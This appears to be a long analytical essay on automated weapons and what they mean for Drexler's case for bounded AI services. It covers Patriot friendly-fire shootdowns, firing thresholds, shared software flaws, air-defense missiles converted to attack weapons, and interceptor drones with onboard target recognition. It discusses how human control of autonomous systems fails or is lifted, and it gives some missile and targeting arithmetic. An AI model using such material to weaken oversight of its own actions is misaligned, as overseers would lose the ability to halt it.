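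- After April 2, batteries needed permission for each shot. Only about half of the 30 days came before that, so the error rate while crews could fire more freely was perhaps twice as high.
- If a false track caused the F/A-18 shootdown, that error depended on how long the radars ran and what interfered with them as well as on how many jets flew past.
- Two mistakes are very few. Even if the eleven engagements were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong shots would run from about 2 to 52 percent.

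Drexler's proposed defenses would probably face a higher ratio of harmless to hostile subjects than Patriot did. Almost every laboratory or factory they monitored would be harmless, so even with a tiny error rate, most alarms could be false.

### Missed threats and false alarms

Setting a weapon to fire less readily reduces mistaken shots but lets more missiles through. For example, the software might score each track by how closely its flight resembles a missile's and recommend firing above some threshold. Missiles mostly score high and aircraft low, but the scores overlap because a jet descending toward a base can resemble a missile diving at the radar. Raising the threshold therefore spares more jets but misses more missiles, and no threshold can prevent both errors while the scores overlap.

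The best threshold depends on the traffic and on the harm each error does. As in the comparison of lives for the Stark, let A be the deaths if a missile hits and B the deaths from a mistaken shot. If every shot succeeds and every missile left alone hits its target, firing saves lives on average when the odds that the track is a missile exceed B / A.

Let L be the number of times likelier the radar data are if the track is a missile than if it is a friendly aircraft. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal L times the ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft. Firing is therefore worthwhile when

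L > (B / A) × (friendly aircraft / missiles).

The table applies this to a jet with a crew of two. The 28 deaths are the toll at Dhahran, while the 1,000 deaths and the ratio of ten to one are invented.

| Situation the crew assumes | Friendly flights per missile | Deaths if a missile hits | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 2003, ordinary warhead | 4,556 | 28 | 325 |
| Iraq in 2003, feared chemical warhead | 4,556 | 1,000 | 9 |
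| Heavy missile attack, ordinary warhead | 10 | 28 | 0.7 |

Fear of a chemical warhead lowers the evidence required to fire from 325 to 9. The coalition had this fear in 2003, and aimed for high-altitude interceptions because of it. In a heavy attack, it makes sense to fire even when the data slightly favor the target being a friendly aircraft. A crew that prepares for a heavy attack but faces the air traffic of 2003 will require about 450 times less evidence than it should.

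Patriot crews were in a similar position. According to Brookings, the Army sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* describes the software inherited from Safeguard as still "biased towards shooting". The Ministry of Defence summary says the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognize generic threats, not to identify false alarms.

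Crews and designers also feel the two errors differently. A missed anti-radiation missile may kill the battery's crew, while a mistaken shot kills someone else. In an exercise, a false alarm may be only a symbol on a screen. People who write criteria under these conditions would understandably keep adding cases that count as threats.

Better information can reduce both errors because it separates the scores. Sometimes waiting is enough to get that information, and it probably would have been for the Tornado. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, recommends "tactical patience", letting a machine accept more risk while it gets a clearer picture. This suits an uncrewed vehicle much better than a battery with soldiers beside it. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors, which would reduce the number of friendly aircraft flying where a battery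 might fire.

A person can sometimes supply information that the system lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, and sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. But relying on expectations can also cause errors, as it did when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

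### What an enemy adds

Iraq flew no aircraft in 2003, so the many jets that coalition batteries had to recognize were the coalition's own. A capable enemy can make recognition harder by leaving less time for each decision or making the signs of hostility less reliable.

A saturation attack mainly reduces the time a crew has to judge each track. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute for one track. With ten tracks in that minute, it would have had about six seconds for each and little choice but to accept the computer's labels. Automatic mode is meant for such attacks, but people are least able to supervise it during them.

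Jamming drowns radar echoes or radio messages in noise, which reduces the time and evidence available for a decision. The radar may detect a target later and measure its motion less accurately. The battery may also lose contact with headquarters, and so lose its information about which aircraft are flying in the wider area.

Decoys make radar data a less reliable guide to which objects are dangerous. If harmless objects can produce the same data as missiles, L is lower for every track that looks like a missile. The battery can wait for more data, or fire at everything and use up its limited ammunition.

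An attacker can also try to resemble harmless traffic, so a track that flies like an airliner is less certain to be one. Defenders can keep sparing such tracks and accept that some attacks will get through, or widen their criteria for firing and endanger real airliners. The laws of war forbid attacking while pretending to be a civilian, which gives defenders some reason to keep sparing these tracks.

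An attack on the radar endangers its crew, and even the possibility of an attack can cause a mistake, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

Scharre describes a more general problem, "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a system's predictable behavior without breaking into its software. A fixed engagement rule is useful partly because its results are predictable. Keeping the rule secret protects it from the enemy but may keep friendly pilots from learning which maneuvers look hostile.

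The Defense Science Board expected later wars to be "more stressing" than Iraq, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at once. The fighting over Kuwait in March 2026 fit that description. CENTCOM reported attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time of the F-15E losses. Treating every jet as friendly would have worked in 2003, but Kuwaiti forces could not use that rule while enemy aircraft were attacking.

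### Harm before anyone can stop it

Since some mistakes will happen anyway, Scharre argues that militaries should also ask how much harm a weapon can do before someone stops it. He calls this its damage potential. It depends on how dangerous each action is, how fast the weapon acts, how long people take to notice and correct the failure, how much ammunition is left and how far the weapon can reach. Leaving reach aside, a rough version is

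harm = h × (the smaller of r × T and M),

where h is the harm from one wrong engagement, r the number of wrong engagements per minute, T the minutes until people stop them and M the number of shots left.

The Gettysburg accident gives a sense of T. The officer who could have canceled the engagements took almost five minutes to order the ship to stop. By then the ship had fired only two missiles, because the captain had to decide on each shot. A weapon that fired at friendly aircraft every ten seconds would have launched about thirty missiles in that time, if it had that many.

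Scharre considers human approval valuable even when it fails to prevent the first mistake, because it makes the weapon pause between engagements and gives people time to notice that something is wrong. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt could have shot down far more aircraft in 2003, because the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred.

That seems right, although Scharre overstates how quickly people regained control. Ten days passed between the two shootdowns, and the shootdowns stopped only when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire.

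In a faster example from financial markets, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes on May 6, 2010, and automated trading at least worsened the fall. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too quickly. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. Scharre points out that war has no outside authority to call a halt, so each military has to build its own circuit breakers.

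His model is C-RAM, the American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. It automatically marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and a person confirms each target before the system fires. The software is better at tracking the aircraft, while the person can react to something its designers did not foresee. But if the operator approves every target, the confirmation no longer works as a check.

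Supervision also depends on access to the weapon. Sailors can physically disable a gun on their own ship, but a remote supervisor relies on a radio link and software. A fault or intrusion that causes bad shots may also block the order to stop.

CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, by contrast, finds that the scenarios people commonly fear from autonomous weapons pose little real risk of fratricide or civilian casualties, partly because militaries use weapons within a larger process for deciding on force. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which a weapon operates outside any such process. But in 2003 much of that process failed too, including identification, communications and air route planning.

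### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect such combinations of failures. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets a failure spread before people can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

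His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck relief valve.

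Perrow concluded that people must live with the risks of the most dangerous systems, shut them down or radically redesign them. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well, because a safety measure, keeping launchers on standby, helped cause it. The Tornado shootdown fits less well. Target identification, IFF and the human operator all failed. Scharre describes these as three independent systems, but the missing IFF reply had helped get the aircraft labeled a missile. Three independent checks that each fail once in a hundred times all fail together once in a million, but if the first failure causes the other two, all three fail once in a hundred.

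The Army had also seen IFF failures and misclassified tracks in exercises and tests. High-reliability theory holds that organizations can run hazardous systems safely for long periods if they look for such warnings and act on them, a habit that Patriot units lacked.

The best evidence Scharre cites for this view comes from American submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After losing USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a program of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13. Other things changed over those forty years, but the program very likely made a substantial difference.

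Scharre doubts that many militaries could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons, and he notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Air defense also differs from submarine safety because an enemy studies the system's weaknesses and changes tactics accordingly. High-reliability methods could probably have saved the Tornado, since they deal well with known faults, but they offer less protection against a combination of conditions that an enemy has just created.

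### Errors that many units share

Identical software adds another danger, because a flaw in one unit is likely to exist in all of them. If 60 batteries each face a similar situation involving a friendly jet, and each has a 1 percent chance of misclassifying it, an average of 0.6 batteries will misclassify it, whether or not their errors are linked.

If 60 batteries each have an independent 1 percent chance of error in a given situation, the chance that ten or more err together is less than one in a billion. If they instead share one flaw that the situation triggers 1 percent of the time, there is a 1 percent chance that all 60 err together. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the shared flaw concentrates them in rare failures of the whole force.

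A second battery with the same flaw is also no check on the first, as the F/A-18 shootdown may have shown. And an enemy who discovers the flaw can try to trigger it deliberately, so the 1 percent error rate is no longer a good guide to how often the system will fail.

Scharre thinks human variety offers protection because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. Patriot crews had similar training, which must have made their errors more alike. Even so, two crews in 2003 distrusted their displays and held fire, while others in similar circumstances fired. Software applying the same rule to the same data would have made the same choice each time.

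A military could run different software on some of its batteries, though it would have to pay for and test each version and train crews on it. With shared software, one correction can fix every unit, but it has to arrive in time, which it did not at Dhahran. A networked AI service could receive a correction much sooner, but a faulty update would spread just as fast.

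## Defensive missiles used to attack

The failures described so far were mistakes, but militaries have also deliberately used air defense missiles to attack. In those cases, the people responsible for the limits lifted them. Most of the known cases come from the war in Ukraine, where both sides have done this. Some required little more than new orders and driving the systems to the border, while others required new parts and a production line.

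### What makes a missile defensive

An interceptor has to be fast enough to catch an aircraft or another missile, and anything that fast can also carry a warhead a long way across the ground. Leaving out the air and the curve of the Earth, a missile whose motor has burned out can travel at most

R = v² / g

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 200 kilometers takes about 1,400 meters a second. Ukrainian assessments give one interceptor for Russia's S-400 system, the 48N6DM, a top speed of about 2,500.

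Whether a missile is defensive depends mostly on the targeting data it receives, where its launcher stands and what orders its crew has, rather than on its motor and airframe. An S-400 crew can defend a city by giving a missile the track of an incoming bomber, or use the same type of missile to attack a city by giving it the coordinates of a warehouse there.

Some limits are physical, and the owner can't remove them. Phalanx bullets come down within about 5.5 kilometers, so no order or setting would let a navy use the gun to shell a town 50 kilometers away. Other limits come from configuration, and an owner can lift them by changing an order, a position, a setting or a program. Limits that depend on replaceable parts are harder to lift, because the owner has to build something.

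Navies knew long before the war in Ukraine that air defense missiles could also be used to attack. The American Talos, an early ship-launched air defense missile, had a secondary role attacking ships and land targets with a nuclear warhead. In April 1988, two American warships hit the Iranian missile boat Joshan with Standard missiles, the family that Aegis ships fire at aircraft.

### Patriot ambushes

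Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023, mainly to protect cities. On May 13, three Russian helicopters and two jets went down across the border in Russia's Bryansk region. Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yuri Ihnat blamed Russian friendly fire and dismissed the idea that Ukraine had used donated systems on Russian soil, according to OSW, a Warsaw research institute. In November he confirmed that a Patriot had shot down all five, The War Zone reports in *Aircraft Downed Inside Russia By Patriot System*.

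In January 2024 a Patriot shot down an A-50, a large radar plane, over the Sea of Azov. The War Zone's *U.S. Army Officer Confirms Russian A-50 Radar Jet Was Shot Down* cites Colonel Clemente, an American air defense officer, as its source. She said German instructors had woken a Ukrainian battery at night, moved it to a simulated air battle and then on again. She wondered why until the first ambushes, about a month later. According to Atlas News (2024), she called the tactic a "SAMbush" and said the crews drove German-supplied, truck-mounted Patriots close to the front line.

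The tactic exposes a scarce weapon to attack. Oleg Katkov, who edits the Ukrainian magazine Defense Express, told DW that bringing Patriots so close to the front was "more than risky". According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, Patriot launchers can stand well forward of the radar and control station, which would reduce the danger to the most valuable parts.

These ambushes are a borderline case of attack, since Patriot was always meant to shoot down military aircraft. But the battery's job had changed from protecting a place to hunting aircraft over enemy territory, and no public account suggests that this required changing the software. The American exemption for local defense would not cover a battery used this way in automatic mode, though an exemption for all air defense systems would.

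### Russia's S-300 and S-400

The S-300 and the newer S-400 are Russia's rough counterparts to Patriot. In July 2022, the governor of Ukraine's Mykolaiv region said that Russia had fired 12 S-300 missiles at ground targets there, and that they were inaccurate even with satellite guidance added. According to The War Zone's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine*, the likely reason is that the missile normally finds its target in the last part of its flight by homing on radar energy that its battery bounces off the target, and a battery can very rarely do this with a building. The missile then has to rely on its own motion sensors and radio corrections, which are probably accurate enough to hit a large area.

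Russia could use air defense missiles against ground targets before the war. EMPR.media's *Russia’s S-400 Arsenal*, the fullest public overview, describes an exercise in May 2011 in which Russian regiments fired five S-300 missiles at ground targets. The Russian military said all five hit, though crews on a test range know the coordinates in advance. Orders and settings may therefore have been enough to use the older missiles this way. In CBS News' *Ukraine's deep strikes leaving Russia short on air defense missiles*, two Ukrainian officials similarly described the change as reconfiguring the missile's trajectory.

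On September 30, 2022, Russia fired 16 S-300 missiles at the city of Zaporizhzhia and its outskirts. Four landed around a car market and a convoy of civilian vehicles, killing 32 people. Eight more missiles killed 15 people in Sloviansk in April 2023. In January 2023, missiles reached Kyiv, more than 200 kilometers from the likely launch area, and markings on the fragments matched the 48N6DM. EMPR.media considers that identification well grounded but not fully confirmed.

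The evidence that Russia fires these missiles at ground targets is very strong. Evidence about their accuracy is poor, and EMPR.media found no verified figure for how far they typically miss. Ukraine has also fired its own S-300 missiles as improvised ballistic weapons, especially early in the invasion, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia more than doubles production of converted SAMs*.

### The SM-6

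The US Navy's SM-6, which Aegis ships fire at aircraft and missiles, can also attack ships, apparently mostly because of a software change. In January 2016 the destroyer USS John Paul Jones used one to sink a retired frigate in a test off Hawaii, and Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced the new role the next month. The missile has its own radar seeker, so it depends less on the launching ship to illuminate the target with radar. The test showed that the change works, but it provided little evidence of the missile's accuracy in battle because the frigate was undefended.

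There seems to be no public case of an interceptor being used to attack in the war with Iran. American ships fired SM-6s at Iranian Shahed drones, which is the missile's original role, according to Militarnyi's summary of a report in The Times. The US Army sank Iranian vessels, including a submarine, with ATACMS, a missile designed for ground attack, General Dan Caine told reporters in a briefing covered by Janes. A military with enough missiles built for strikes has little reason to use interceptors instead.

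### New hardware in old missiles

The S-200 is a Soviet system from the 1960s whose missile is nearly 11 meters long and weighs about 7 tonnes. In July 2023 Russia's Defense Ministry said Ukraine had converted S-200 missiles to a "strike variant" and fired them at Crimea and the Rostov and Kaluga regions (DefenseMirror, *Ukrainians Rework S-200 Anti-Aircraft Missiles to Strike Russian Ground Targets*, 2023). Ukraine never officially confirmed this. The Kyiv Independent quotes an unnamed government source who told the BBC that the S-200s seemed to be "working well so far". The newspaper also says the missile needs a few modifications to hit ground targets accurately.

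Trench Art treats two of the strikes as confirmed, one on an industrial site in Bryansk and one on Taganrog, a Russian port. The Taganrog missile hit a city block of no obvious military value, and its target was probably the air base just northwest of the city. This apparent miss is the best public clue to the missile's accuracy, and it suggests that the accuracy is poor. Ukraine also kept using the S-200 for air defense, its original purpose. UNITED24 Media reports that one hit a Russian bomber at 308 kilometers in April 2024.

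Russia has gone furthest in converting defensive missiles for attack. The RM-48U was originally a practice target for air defense crews, built in factories from expired interceptors. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses RM-48U Target Missiles in Strike on Ukraine* (2026) reported that fragments of one were found in Ukraine after an attack on January 20, 2026. At first it wasn't clear whether that missile carried a warhead or served as a decoy. By June, Ukrainian military intelligence listed the RM-48U as a strike missile. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles against Ukraine per month* (2026) gives the agency's production figures of more than 200 in 2025 and over 480 planned for 2026.

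Sources disagree on the missile's accuracy and range. Euromaidan Press calls it highly inaccurate, with no course correction and at most half the range of Russia's main ballistic missile, the Iskander-M. In September, Ukrainian intelligence published an analysis of the missile's parts. Militarnyi's summary, *RM-48U for the S-400 Carries a 199-kg Warhead* (2026), lists a satellite navigation system and gives a range of 400 kilometers. The analysis is better evidence on guidance because it names specific components. The 400-kilometer range looks like an upper limit, because at the top reported speed of six times the speed of sound, the formula above allows only about 420 kilometers even without air resistance.

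Russia fired about 15 RM-48Us a month in the first half of 2026 and 46 in the first 20 days of July, according to Defense Express' *russia Has Up to 17 S-400 Launchers Adapted to Fire RM-48U Missiles*. In four attacks aimed mainly at Kyiv and its region that July and August, Ukraine counted 98 missiles in a category that combines the Iskander-M and the S-400, and shot down five. The number of converted interceptors among the 98 isn't public. The August 5 attack killed 17 people, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that Ukraine's depleted defenses stopped no missiles.

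A converted interceptor that misses its target can still hurt the defender by using up its interceptors. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a London defense institute, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine must either ignore these missiles and risk civilian casualties or fire scarce Patriot or SAMP/T missiles at them. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each of the 480 converted missiles planned for 2026 would use more than three-quarters of the 620 Patriot interceptors that Lockheed Martin delivered worldwide in 2025. Ukrainian officials told CBS News that using S-300s for strikes may have contributed to a Russian shortage of them.

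The Ukrainian firm Fire Point calls its FP-7 strike missile a "clone" of the 48N6 interceptor with different guidance and controls, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fire Point posts video of FP-7 ballistic missile tests*. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that the firm claims a range of 200 kilometers and a typical miss of 14 meters. Fire Point now plans to bring the design back to defense with a version called the FP-7.X, which would intercept ballistic missiles. Its first interception test is due by about July 2027, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Fire Point CEO details Freyja anti-ballistic missile project*.

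### How well the limits resisted their owners

| Case | Main change | Evidence of use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian Patriots, 2023–24 | Position and orders | Strong; Ukrainian and American officers confirmed it | Five aircraft hit on one day; misses not public |
| Russian S-300s, from 2022 | Orders and settings, perhaps added guidance | Strong | Poor by most accounts; no verified figure |
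| American SM-6, 2016 | Mostly software | Strong, but from a test | Sank a target ship |
| Ukrainian S-200s, 2023 | Probably hardware | Moderate; never officially confirmed | Apparent miss at Taganrog |
| Russian RM-48U, 2026 | Hardware | Strong for use; details come from Ukraine | Disputed |

The cases support the claim that limits kept in settings are weak much better than the claim that limits built into hardware are strong. Ukraine switched Patriot batteries from guarding cities to hunting aircraft within weeks of receiving them. But Russia and probably Ukraine also rebuilt old missiles, so hardware limits didn't stop determined owners either.

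Having to modify hardware did make the change slower and easier to see. Ukrainian intelligence can count the launchers that Russia has modified for the RM-48U (up to 17) and has linked at least 63 companies to the missile. An order to use the same hardware differently would not leave this kind of evidence. Outsiders who want warning that a defensive system is changing its purpose should therefore prefer limits that can't be removed without factory work.

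The S-300's physical limits still applied when it was used to attack ground targets, but they did little to protect people on the ground. Its warheads are small and can't pierce concrete, so they work poorly against bunkers. They are still deadly in a street, and their inaccuracy increases the danger there because a missile aimed at a factory may hit an apartment building. A physical limit protects people only if it restricts the harm itself, as the short range of a Phalanx gun does.

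These cases can't show how often owners lift such limits, because they include only the owners who did. Many countries have had Patriots for decades without using them for ambushes. Ukraine was also fighting an invasion, which would lead almost any government to reconsider its rules.

A defender of bounded systems could correctly reply that people made every one of these changes, and that no missile system widened its own task or switched from defense to attack by itself. This matters a good deal for Drexler's argument, because nothing in the record of converted missiles suggests that a narrow system turns into an agent with goals of its own.

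The same defender would be less convincing in arguing that the changes were made openly, so that voters and allies could object. The United States announced the SM-6's new role, but Ukraine denied the first Patriot ambush for six months and has never confirmed the S-200 strikes on ground targets. Anyone who relies on a defensive system's limits, including an ally who donated it, has to trust whoever controls it as well as the machine. If an AI service's limits are mostly permissions and instructions, its owner could change its purpose faster than Ukraine moved its Patriots, and with less for outsiders to see.

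### The dispute over stability

Rivals have long worried about missile defenses even when nobody converts them into offensive weapons. In the Cold War, each superpower deterred the other by being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 900 of them. If the attacker has a defense that can stop 100 missiles, it would be nearly useless against the full force but could stop the 100 that survived. Such a defense could thus make striking first more attractive, and the other side might build more missiles in response. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses largely for this reason.

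Supporters of missile defense argue that a limited system protects against accidental launches and smaller nuclear powers without threatening an arsenal the size of Russia's, and that it makes any attacker less sure of success. Whether they are right depends mostly on how large and effective the defense is, and on how large the rival expects it to become. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defenses, in 2002.

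The land-based Aegis sites in Romania and Poland raised both this dispute and the problem of conversion. They use a version of the Mk 41 launcher, which on ships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that the sites therefore broke a 1987 treaty banning ground-launched missiles of that range. The State Department replied that the sites lacked the software and supporting hardware to fire Tomahawks. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the Pentagon test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk 41. The Pentagon said the test system was not the same as the one in Romania, and the two configurations did differ.

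## Drone interceptors that search for their own targets

A Patriot battery fires from the ground at objects its radar is tracking. To counter cheap attack drones, militaries are now turning to small interceptors that fly out to meet the target and increasingly recognize it with their own cameras. These interceptors loosen several of the limits that kept older defenses narrow, because those limits depended partly on the weapon staying in one place.

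### Why cheap drones strain fixed defenses

The most common long-range attack drone is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a propeller-driven aircraft about 3.5 meters long that flies to programmed coordinates and explodes. The US Army secretary testified that it costs $30,000 to $50,000, as Altman (2026) reported in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army to secure Coyote interceptors in first long-term deal*, which is the price of 80 to 133 Shaheds.

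Drones also come in large numbers. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and nearly 2,000 drones in the first week of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. Ukraine's president said the defenders used over 800 Patriot interceptors in three days, more than Ukraine had received from its allies in four years of war. Many of those were presumably fired at ballistic missiles, but each one fired at a drone leaves fewer for the missiles, which little else can stop.

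Drones that fly low and slowly are hard to find because a radar filter strict enough to remove birds can also remove a small drone. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in NV's *Syrskyi* that by March 2026 Russia's Shaheds had begun flying at extremely low altitudes. Armies also fly many drones of their own, often similar in size and speed to the enemy's.

Newer drones with jet engines can also cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Speed alone probably can't explain a tenfold cut, since the jets are perhaps two or three times as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed. Six seconds may be a worst case in which the crew also detects the drone late.

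### How much each weapon decides

Of the defenses against drones, fixed guns and jammers most resemble older point defenses. A jammer disrupts a drone's radio link or satellite navigation, so it does little against a drone that needs neither. Some guns now aim automatically, and private air defense units in Ukraine had destroyed over 60 targets with automated turrets by early November. That is a small number compared with the more than 8,000 drones and missiles intercepted in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

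An operator chooses the target for Raytheon's Coyote Block 2 interceptor, and a radar on the ground guides the interceptor toward it. American forces have used it in combat in the Middle East, and the Army planned to have 6,000 built by 2029, according to Roaten, in *US Army details acquisition plans for Coyote C-UAS capability*. In its 2027 budget, the Army requests $111 million for 800 interceptors, GovCon Wire reports, or about $139,000 each.

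Interceptors with onboard vision steer themselves over the last stretch of the flight. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes how a Ukrainian operator flies the interceptor toward an enemy drone and locks it in the sights. An aim-hold system may take over the steering several hundred meters from the target, but the operator still chooses whether to ram the drone, drop a net on it or set off a charge.

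A newer Ukrainian system, tested in combat near Kharkiv, leaves less to the operator. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*, the operator selects a target on a screen and gives the command to engage. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it and attacks by itself. The ministry calls 95 percent of the process automated, but the remaining 5 percent includes the decision about what to attack.

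Merops, an American system that Ukraine also uses, combines a radar, a launcher and a control station with interceptors costing about $15,000 each. The interceptors can fly by remote control or autonomously.

The most independent type patrols an area and picks its own targets. Israel's Harpy has done this since the 1990s, but it attacks radars on the ground. There seems to be no well-documented case of an interceptor drone doing the same in the air during combat. Interceptor hardware is getting closer to supporting this. Coyote Block 3NK and Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor that the American company Anduril unveiled in 2023, can both loiter and return for reuse, but that doesn't mean their software is allowed to choose a target.

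| Type | Example | Who or what picks the target | What the weapon decides after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jammer | Tower 22's defenses in 2024 | Usually the crew | Nothing; it launches no weapon |
| Radar-guided interceptor | Coyote Block 2 | The operator | How to follow the guidance |
| Interceptor with onboard vision | Ukraine's Kharkiv system | The operator | Which object in view is the target |
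| Patrolling weapon | Harpy | The weapon, in an area people set | Whether, when and what to attack |

### Cost and success in 2026

Ukraine provides most of the evidence on interceptor drones. Its Sting costs about $2,000 to $2,500, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026). But the cost of destroying a drone depends on how many interceptors it takes. If each costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is

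c / p.

Official figures for p disagree widely. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a success rate above 60 percent. By the commander-in-chief's count in NV, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, a rate of about 24 percent. The council may have left out flights that never found a target.

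If every flight uses up a $2,500 Sting, destroying one drone costs about $4,200 at the higher success rate and $10,500 at the lower, both much less than the price of a Shahed. For a $15,000 Merops, the figures are $25,000 and $63,000. The Army secretary told Congress that Merops puts the United States "on the right end of the cost curve", but that is true only if at least 30 to 50 percent of interceptors succeed, depending on the Shahed's price. Even an interceptor that costs more than its target can be worth firing, since the target might otherwise hit a power station or a barracks.

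Sources also disagree about interceptors' share of the drones Ukraine shoots down. Ukraine's Air Force said interceptors destroyed about one in three of the Russian drones brought down last winter (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). The commander-in-chief put their share at over 70 percent for Shaheds around Kyiv in February. Both figures can be right if Ukraine concentrates its interceptors near the capital. DroneXL, citing The Economist, gives 70 percent for all the Shaheds destroyed in January, which is harder to reconcile with the Air Force's figure.

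By spring the interceptors were working on a large scale, and Russia responded with jet-powered drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and they fault Ukraine's leaders for not anticipating them. Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of the 2,730 launched in September. That figure had reached 80 percent by December 6, according to Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, cited in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). He put the rate for ordinary Shaheds at 95 to 100 percent, depending on the weather.

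Ukraine's defenses against jet drones improved a great deal, but the number getting past them fell by only about a tenth. About 290 a week got past in September. In one week of late November, when Russia was launching about 1,100 a week, Ukraine shot down 77 percent and 255 still got past, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Interceptor drones account for only part of the improvement, because Ukraine's piloted F-16s make 40 percent of the jet drone shootdowns.

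There is less evidence from American use. The Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days of the start of the war with Iran, but its secretary didn't say how many drones they had destroyed. The first reported American success came only in July, in Kuwait, according to a Business Insider report summarized in InternetUA's *США збили "Шахед" дроном-перехоплювачем, який протестували в Україні* (2026). According to the same report, Merops has destroyed more than 1,000 Shaheds in Ukraine. By October the Army had made Merops a program of record, a regular part of its plans and budget, after a 142-day process described in Newdick's *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (2026).

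### Recognizing a target from a picture

An interceptor with learned recognition identifies its target by appearance, while Phalanx uses simple tests of heading and speed. Developers train a neural network on many labeled images until it can recognize features such as a Shahed's triangular wing. In flight, the network searches each camera frame and marks and scores any object that resembles a known type. If the score is above a threshold, the guidance software steers the interceptor to keep that object centered in the frame.

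Shape is in some ways better evidence than speed and heading. A helicopter and a Shahed can fly toward the same town at the same speed, but they look nothing alike. But nobody can read the learned rule the way a sailor can read Phalanx's speed limits. Developers can only test it on examples, which may not include the fog, camouflage or new drone model that the interceptor later encounters.

The picture also arrives late. An object of width w at distance d fills about

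n = N × w / (2d × tan(θ/2))

pixels, where N is the width of the image in pixels and θ is the camera's field of view. Take an invented but ordinary camera with 640 pixels and a 40-degree view. A Shahed's 2.5-meter wingspan fills about two pixels at a kilometer, seven at 300 meters and 22 at 100 meters. Seven pixels may be enough to follow a dot but are probably not enough to tell whose drone it is.

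While an interceptor flying at 280 kilometers an hour closes the last 300 meters to a Shahed, a person watching the video has a little over two seconds to notice a mistake if the two meet head-on, and about eleven if the interceptor is chasing from behind.

The interceptor may also pursue a different object from the one the operator chose. The operator picks a track on a screen, and the interceptor then searches near the predicted position for something that matches it. If a friendly drone is closer to that position, the software could attack it instead. According to Hawley's 2017 account, a Patriot interceptor's seeker did much the same in the F/A-18 shootdown. No error rate for the Ukrainian recognition software seems to be public.

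### Which limits loosen

The limit on space changes most. Phalanx threatens roughly the same circle of sea around its ship throughout an engagement, while an interceptor carries its dangerous area with it. If the radio link fails, the operator no longer knows exactly where that area is. An interceptor with speed v could, after time T without contact, be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (vT)².

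At 280 kilometers an hour, that is about 68 square kilometers after one minute and 1,700 after five.

Drone interceptors that search for their own targets can also operate for longer after someone authorizes them. A Phalanx burst lasts seconds, but a patrolling interceptor can stay in the air for hours, and aircraft that weren't there when someone authorized it may have arrived since.

Human authority over an interceptor depends on its link to the operator, which an enemy will try to jam. Onboard recognition is valuable largely because it lets the interceptor finish its job when the link is jammed, as Merops's designers intended, but the operator then cannot call it off.

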